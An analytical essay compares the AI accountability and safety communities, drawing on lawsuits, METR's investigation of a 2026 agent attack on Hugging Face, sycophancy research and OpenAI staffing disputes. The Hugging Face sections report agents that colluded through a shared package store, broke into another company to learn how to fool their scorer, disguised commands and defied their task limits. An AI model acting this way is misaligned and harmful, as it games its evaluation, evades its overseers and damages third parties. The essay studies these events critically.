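On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, using laws much older than the company. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares.

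According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked the platform over two and a half days. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint says OpenAI's answers to subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

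OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its customers' data or its services, and that it is strengthening its safeguards. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI also argues that the case concerns a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If so, the problem is more serious, but the state may also find it harder to show that OpenAI was unusually careless.

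Loss of control is the safety community's central fear, but the suit follows the accountability community's model, in which a public official asks questions, the company has to answer, and a court can impose consequences. METR could investigate the attack and publish its findings, but it couldn't penalise OpenAI.

Older laws may also cover incidents that SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception counts if it is directed against its developer's controls and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was testing for that behaviour. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it.

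The penalties depend on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If misleading a million Californians counted as a million violations, it would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its conduct under court orders, which might matter more than the fines.

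The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public about its safety practices, so a company that had said less might be harder to sue. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

### Displacement, party politics or business pressure?

States with frontier laws have some of the stronger rules on automated decisions. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. We would expect weaker rules in these states if attention to frontier risks were leading legislatures to neglect present harms, as proponents of the distraction argument predict.

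California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's. Businesses will generally have to offer people a way to opt out or appeal to a human (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But the rules apply only when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement, so they are narrower than Colorado's in that respect. Colorado, which weakened its law, is not among the three states with frontier AI laws in AEI's report.

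Party politics explains much of the American pattern. Democrats govern all three states with frontier AI laws. In a press release, the Justice Department accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Tech Policy Press replied that the original law didn't require companies to embed an ideology, only to protect people against discrimination. Texas, which Republicans govern, passed a law in 2025 that bans using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under that law, unequal results alone don't prove intent.

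Partisanship doesn't explain everything, though. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6 for the weaker law, in a legislature that Democrats control. Business pressure is a better explanation for Colorado, and perhaps for the EU. Rules on hiring and lending affect employers and banks across the economy, so many organisations have a reason to fight the accountability community's laws. The heaviest duties in SB 53 affect only a few companies, most of which already did much of what it requires.

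The best evidence for displacement comes from Britain's institute and the EU's code of practice. In both cases, one group of officials and experts had to choose priorities for frontier models, and the group kept weapons and loss of control but set aside discrimination. But Britain renamed its institute days after siding with the United States in Paris, so the government may have been trying to please Washington.

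Researchers could compare the fate of hiring bills and frontier bills only in Democratic states, which would remove much of the effect of party. If the hiring bills failed mostly where employers lobbied hardest, business pressure would be a better explanation than displacement. The British institute's staffing records could show whether people who worked on bias moved to frontier threats. In Washington, a later Democratic administration might restore work on bias, as the partisan explanation predicts, or keep the frontier tests and leave bias out.

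Congress could also trade one agenda for the other. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senate negotiators went further on safety in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. If the final text overrode rules like Colorado's in exchange for those powers, the safety agenda would directly displace the accountability agenda, even if partisan or business pressure had produced the deal.

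## What did the accountability community miss?

The accountability community missed how fast AI would improve and how many kinds of work it would be able to do. It also paid little attention to harm that starts with an AI system's own behavior, and to accidents inside AI companies before a product is released. Most of these count as misses because the evidence was available, most members ignored or denied the issue, and later events showed that it mattered.

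The charge doesn't fit everyone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "AI capability deniers" among the caricatures each side draws of the other. Judging a particular text is fairer, and the obvious choice is the paper over which Gebru left Google.

### What "Stochastic Parrots" claimed

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. They presented the paper at FAccT in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT's release. Models were growing quickly, from BERT's 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 2019 to Switch-C's 1.57 trillion in 2021.

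Much of the paper is about data, environmental damage and the price of computing. The computing used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Bender and colleagues argued that poor communities would suffer most of the environmental damage and benefit least, and that high prices would limit who could do research.

They also argued that a huge collection of web text does not represent humanity. The text for OpenAI's GPT-2 came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filtering could make this worse. One dataset's makers threw out every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, which removed pornography but also pages by gay writers. Models trained on such text would repeat and amplify its prejudices. Companies were also gathering more text than anyone could document afterwards, which they called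 "documentation debt".

The paper's title comes from its claim that language models do not really understand language. A model learns which words tend to follow which, but its training text contains only the words, not what they refer to. On this view, its output seems coherent because readers supply the meaning, as they do when another person speaks. Bender and colleagues therefore called such a model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. They also doubted that high benchmark scores were bringing researchers any closer to real language understanding.

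### Cost, data and bias since 2021

The warning about documentation has held up best. Anthropic's 210-page system card for Claude Fable 5.1 spends less than a page on training data.

The warning about who can afford to do research also looks right. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, supplied by OpenAI, in six days. Few university departments could spend that much on one study.

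The record on bias is more mixed. Models still treat people differently by race and sex, but not always in the direction the paper expected. Studies of hiring decisions have found bias in both directions. Training from human feedback may partly explain this. If so, an auditor can't work out a model's bias from its training text and has to measure it.

The environmental argument is harder to judge because Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh the models' environmental harm against their benefits. Those benefits depend on what the models can do, which the paper got wrong.

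### A proof that a computer can check

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut that version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

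A proof written by a language model and checked in Lean directly challenges the idea that readers supply the coherence in a model's text. Lean rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, and it doesn't read meaning into fluent text as a person might.

Software is a similar test, though announcements about it need more care. In May 2026, Google said that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan criticized the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long. Google released neither the code nor the logs, and because students often write toy operating systems, the agents might have copied one. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil* and don't readily accept claims about what AI can do, but they and their colleagues agreed that the project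 added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

A proof can't settle whether Claude means anything by it, because one can still argue that Claude has no intention to communicate. But the paper also drew practical conclusions, including that language models succeed only at tasks a system can approach by manipulating the form of language. If those tasks include proving the Riemann hypothesis, the limit rules out very little.

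A better defence is that Bender and colleagues may have been right about the models of 2021. They were describing models trained only to predict text, whereas developers now also train models on human ratings and reward them for completing tasks.

That defence doesn't cover the paper's list of harms, which includes stereotypes, abuse, extremist recruitment, leaked personal data and the arrest of a man by Israeli police after software mistranslated his Facebook post. Most of these happen because people believe or repeat fluent text, and none happens because a model is very good at something dangerous. The paper's example of "dangerous knowledge" someone might seek from a model is tax avoidance advice, and the paper assumes the user would know not to trust the answer. Five years later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could give meaningful help with a chemical or biological weapon.

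In their 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues noted that this type of model kept improving with size, and that the newest ones could attempt new tasks after seeing few examples or none. They also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. Nobody could fairly expect them to have predicted the Riemann proof, but they could have run a pre-mortem on the assumption that the models would become competent, as safety researchers were already doing.

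The denial of AI's capabilities continued after the early evidence against it. Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors called the powerful minds in the 2023 pause letter imaginary, and in October 2026 Gebru was still telling Democracy Now! that the systems were faulty and oversold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account of the July 2026 attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote.

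In the second week of July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

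According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents had broken in to steal the answers. But the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

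Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. The report's LessWrong page quotes one agent that refused after identifying the activity as malicious. Other agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, though METR saw this only in small trials.

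Words such as "expected" and "refused" describe what the agents wrote and did. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to saying that the agents "wanted" anything, and points out that a scientist could describe a virus in the same dramatic terms. That is a fair point about feelings, but it isn't reassuring, because people have to contain viruses even though viruses feel nothing.

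### Did OpenAI lose control?

For several days, the agents ignored the limits in their instructions, worked together when they were supposed to work alone, and broke into another company.

An ordinary repair had already failed. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the shared package store. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh store on 6 July. By 8 July, agents were leaving messages in the new store.

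But the attack wasn't a loss of control in the safety community's stronger sense, in which nobody has a clear way to regain it. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to get passing scores, and the transcript tampering it saw was meant to fool the scorer rather than people. The report doesn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour, or the later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

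The evidence also has weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model made errors, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

Understanding this problem didn't require a theory of superintelligence. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that cheats to earn its reward. The agents in July had the same fault, but they were much more skilled and had internet access. Accountability researchers could have taken up the problem at any point in those ten years, but they mostly treated harm as the result of how people design and use a system. They had good reason to, since people have long used "the computer did it" as an excuse. But this focus left them with little to say about behavior that no designer or user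 had asked for.

### Harm before release

About 95% of the agents that METR linked to the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. METR couldn't question this model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident.

The accountability community's best-known methods would not have detected it. *Gender Shades* and ProPublica examined systems already in use, and the AI Incident Database relies mostly on news stories.

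Some of the community's work did cover what happens inside companies. The audit that Raji, Smart and colleagues designed in 2020 takes place before launch, but auditors use its testing stage to look for harm that the product might do later. In July the test itself did the harm, and an auditor listing the people OpenAI's future product might affect would have had no particular reason to think of Hugging Face.

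The community has more of an excuse for this gap. In 2020 a language model that could only produce text couldn't do much damage from inside a laboratory. The gap became serious once developers gave models tools and let them run for days. It was obvious by the summer of 2026, and the problem went well beyond OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from closed test environments to cheat.

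METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. One reader on the LessWrong page wanted AI investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the American board that investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies refuse. The accountability community has worked on questions like these for years, so it could contribute a lot to this work.

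### Products that do not work

The accountability community's strongest reply is that many AI products fail. Deborah Raji and three co-authors argued this in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), complaining that debates about AI ethics tend to assume that products do what their sellers claim. Some products attempt the impossible, such as spotting criminals by their faces. Others have engineering faults, break down in use, or never had the advertised abilities. These failures can harm people, as when someone loses a benefit because of a broken fraud detector.

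This is still true of many systems in use, and better models haven't removed the problem. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) summarises a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two agents have the same accuracy, each succeeding in 90% of their attempts at ten tasks. One always completes the same nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so a buyer can avoid giving it that task. The other fails at every task one time in ten, unpredictably, so most employers would much prefer the first.

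The reply fails when critics use it to argue that fears of losing control assume too much competence, because a system can be both unreliable and dangerous, as the agents in July were. Many were working on broken exercises. They misjudged how OpenAI would score them, got in one another's way and crashed some of their own machines, but they still broke into Hugging Face. Raji and her co-authors' argument could have served as a warning about frontier models, because a malfunction does more damage when the system is capable.

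### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could matter as much as electricity. They argue that people should still treat it as a tool and can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its large economic effects to take decades, because new methods have to be turned into products, and organisations then have to adopt those products and change how they work.

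The economic part has held up so far. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited unemployment below 5% and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In a later essay, quoted by the software developer Willison, they argue that AI has not caused mass layoffs even in software engineering, where few regulations restrict its use.

But slow adoption doesn't protect against an attack like the one in July. Kapoor and Narayanan had said in May that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The same applies to agents that attack without anyone telling them to, such as OpenAI's internal model, which had no customers.

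It is less clear whether people can control AI without breakthroughs. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames governance. METR thinks the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Proper isolation would have helped too. Both are ordinary precautions, as the essay would predict. But OpenAI had also told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and they spent days looking for ways around that rule. Better isolation limits what disobedient agents can do, but nobody yet knows how to make agents obey reliably.

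Kapoor and Narayanan oppose "extraordinary" government intervention and would rather make society more resilient to attacks. They object partly because such intervention restricts companies for harm that other people do with their tools. That objection is reasonable when a criminal misuses a chatbot, but much weaker for the July attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. A rule on how companies test unreleased models would restrict the company responsible.

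The two have also qualified their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he gave that July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, though it doesn't worry him much. The qualification is sensible, but it concedes a good deal, because a rapid, self-reinforcing jump in ability is one of the main things safety researchers fear.

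In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay arguing from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research (*At a glance*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later. It doesn't refute their argument, because the hypothesis is a fixed question with an answer that a computer can check. But anyone who relies on the current limits of agents has to keep checking whether those limits still hold.

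### Who controls AI

The strongest reply is that people in the second wave asked early on who should govern these systems. In 2021, Bender and colleagues already worried that machine-written text could enter public life with no one accountable for it.

The July attack gave this concern plenty of support, in ways that people who had spent years studying corporate power would have expected. OpenAI decided to run the agents and turn off the filters. It also set the dates that the outside investigators could cover, agreed a list of questions with them beforehand, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text.

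Yet asking who controls AI can imply that somebody does. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies are responsible for what their models do even though they don't fully control them. A court could hold OpenAI liable for what happened in July, which would give every developer a reason to be more careful. But developers would still need a way to keep their agents within the rules, and the accountability community had left that problem almost entirely to safety researchers.

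## What did AI safety miss?

AI safety researchers understood early why a chatbot might flatter people, but few asked how flattery would affect lonely or unwell users. The community also kept trusting AI developers to restrain themselves after the evidence stopped justifying it, and it let a small group decide which harms to set thresholds for. It did better on the danger of a race between developers, which it warned about for years, although some of its members later joined one.

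### Chatbots and people in distress

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble recently settled claims against Meta. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to a single set of allegations.

Private plaintiffs have brought more specific claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, filed three suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

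These are allegations, and someone who was already ill might have come to harm without a chatbot. But many people are at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Some of them may have got useful help, but if a chatbot responded badly to only 6% of them, that would be 72,000 people a week.

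### Flattery as a badly specified goal

The safety community's own ideas explain why a chatbot might agree with a delusion. A developer wants the model to help people but can't measure help directly, so it trains the model on signs of approval, such as raters' choices or thumbs-up clicks. People often approve of answers that agree with them. In 2021 the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that such training could produce "sycophants", models that do whatever wins approval. Two years later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

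Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can make a model flatter people most of the time. If 55 of 100 raters prefer the flattering answer, the reward model scores it about 0.2 higher. With a penalty weight of 0.1 for drifting from its earlier behaviour, a model that began by flattering people half the time will end up doing so about 88% of the time. Most of that flattery is harmless, since it concerns things like holiday plans and poems. But it can do the most harm to someone in a manic episode, who may also reward agreement more warmly than anyone else.

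In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because it made the model too flattering. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because early users liked it and none of the tests that could block a launch measured flattery.

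Safety researchers predicted the mechanism, and some measured it years before most of the lawsuits, but they treated it mainly as an early sign of models that deceive their overseers. The thresholds in frontier safety frameworks mostly concerned weapons, hacking and loss of control, so a chatbot could encourage a user's delusion without crossing any of them. AI safety therefore partly missed this harm. Anthropic's recent tests of long conversations about suicide show that developers could have measured it if they had chosen to.

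### Sexual images made without consent

A model that flatters its users fails to do what its makers intended. Software that turns a photograph of a woman into a fake nude does exactly what its user asks, so an alignment researcher who looks for a mismatch between the request and the result won't find one.

The harm from sexual deepfakes was well known. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without consent. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in ordinary pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which seemed to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children is based on about 100 pictures.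 It also counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised and didn't establish how many people had consented. X restricted the feature in January 2026.

The safety community's concept of misuse covers sexual deepfakes. A widely read 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, warned about fake videos, but its example was of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. Developers later built classifiers to block requests about biological weapons, and the same kind of tool can block requests for sexual images. Sexual deepfakes are a clearer miss than flattery, because they already had many victims in 2019 and most safety researchers left the subject to others. Häggström's division of the two fields still puts deepfakes under ethics.

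### What safety researchers count as their mistakes

People in AI safety have been open about their mistakes. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts on behalf of the research group FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them whether the field had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much abstract argument, too little evidence | 9 |
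| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the public | 6 |
| Helping to bring about the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring to a few leaders | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and the public | 3 |

The counts are minimums because the conversations didn't all cover the same topics. All 17 people accepted to some degree that AI poses an existential risk, and none came from MIRI, which several of them criticised. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's abstract work, arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did much of it.

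Two interviewees said safety researchers had dismissed AI ethics too quickly because extinction seemed infinitely more important. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, argued that the two fields want many of the same things, including independent audits and safety criteria that a system must meet before release. He thought it quite possible that the safety community had been harmful to the world overall.

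### Safe developers in a race

Worries about safety helped inspire the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Daniel Filan said in an interview that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Jamie Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI because, he said, ChatGPT made politicians pay attention.

The AI safety community recognised the danger of a race to build AI early on. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in 2013 and found that more teams, and more hostility between them, could raise the risk of disaster. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Two laboratories are equally likely to finish first, and a carefully built system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Without a disaster, winning is worth 100 to a laboratory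 and losing is worth 40, for an average of 70. If both are careful, each can expect 0.98 × 70 = 68.6.

Suppose that cutting back on tests raises a laboratory's chance of winning to 70%, but also raises the chance of disaster to 10% if it wins. Against a careful rival, its expected payoff is now 74.8, so it cuts back. The rival can then expect 54.6 if it stays careful and 63 if it cuts back, so it cuts back too. Both end up with 63, less than if both had stayed careful, and the risk of disaster is five times as high. If each trusted the other to use the technology well, so that losing was worth 90, neither would gain by cutting back.

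In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to address this problem by promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. However, the charter let OpenAI decide when that promise applied. The safety community had foreseen the incentive to race but gave too little thought to who would enforce such promises. Three of McLean's interviewees said that for a long time most of the field considered policy a dead end and hoped that developers would adopt its technical solutions.

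Evidence against that hope built up at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), three board members who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats after the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and the company quickly rehired him. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of a team working on controlling superhuman AI. He said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

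That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compares the dispute to earlier ones at Meta, Google and Twitter, which had also hired idealistic people to build safeguards. Google's 2020 dispute with Gebru could have served as a warning. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that some former employees did turn to outside authorities, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

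In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this but, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), doesn't dispute that it assigned areas such as biology and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety. TNW describes this as the third safety team the company has broken up, but concedes that specialists may do more good alongside the engineers. OpenAI also slowed its next model that month, after finding that the model's hacking skills had reached a critical threshold.

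### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its outside investigation. Former colleagues of Wang, a programme manager, credit her with the word "pacing" for a slowdown that lets safety catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for such a slowdown.

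The three say OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access for recruiting, and says she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

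OpenAI says all three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a memo to staff, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company.

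The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment. A company is entitled to fire people who leak secrets, and it may have legal reasons to keep the details private. But without those details, staff who deal with outside evaluators can't tell what would get them fired. The three researchers warned that colleagues were afraid to speak up. If they are right, METR could lose useful sources even if every dismissal was justified.

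### Who chose the risks

The people who build frontier models, those who test them and those who fund research on their safety often know one another. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later led safety at the US government's testing centre. Transformer's sources think people generally handle these ties in good faith. Still, few of the people who decide what counts as a catastrophic risk are accountable to the public.

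*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that most frontier safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, so a developer doesn't have to act under its framework if a model systematically disadvantages black users in hiring or housing. The paper names two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

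Silva and Oduro also had a language model classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers in 2025.

| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
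| Name black communities | 0 | 77 papers |

The zero depends partly on the sorting rules, which put most papers on social bias in language models in the ethics group and so remove many papers that would mention race from the safety group. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions could produce some of the findings, and they add checks on wording and venue. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. The rules also left 91 papers evaluating harmful outputs in the safety group, and none of them made race a substantial topic.

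The most useful finding is that safety work can have harmful side effects. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harmed groups such as speakers of African American English. All of them presented this as an ethics problem, but safety researchers can't fairly leave it to another field, because the safeguards themselves cause the harm.

The omissions in the frameworks are real whatever their origin, but Silva and Oduro go on to claim that they follow from the field's intellectual roots in eugenics. For that they rely on Gebru and Torres's account of the TESCREAL movements. Their own data can't test the claim, because they coded race only in safety and ethics papers and so can't show whether safety researchers mention it less than machine-learning researchers in general. If papers on faster image classifiers mention race just as rarely, a habit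 of writing about models rather than people would explain the pattern equally well. The paper also uses the shortened quotation from Hinton that Häggström objected to.

The safety community has done some work on who holds power. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group, including the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize control of a country. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, and AI could replace both. This work overlaps with the accountability community's concern about who governs these systems, though it deals with coups rather than an employer's power over job applicants.

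Richard Ngo, one of McLean's interviewees, thought the safety community sought too much power by raising large sums, placing people in companies and governments, and keeping information secret. Outsiders can't easily tell whether good intentions or ambition motivate this. He recommended that the community be more open and explain the risks in ways the public can understand.

### The case for specialising

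Safety researchers can reply that their field was small and had to choose which problems to work on. In 2015 very few people worked on controlling advanced AI, while civil rights lawyers, journalists and a growing number of computer scientists already worked on discrimination. One more person could therefore make a bigger difference in AI safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also openly left fairness and privacy to others.

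This is a good defence against the charge of neglecting biased hiring software, which outsiders could study without the safety community's help. It is weaker for chatbots, because only a developer's staff and invited testers can examine a model before its release, and only the developer can see how millions of distressed people use it afterwards. Many of the people with that access were safety researchers, so few others could have worked on the problem.

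Specialising in a few risks also became harder to defend once governments adopted the same list. A research group that studies only weapons and loss of control takes nothing away from people who study bias, but Britain's AI institute did take something away from them when it dropped bias from its work.
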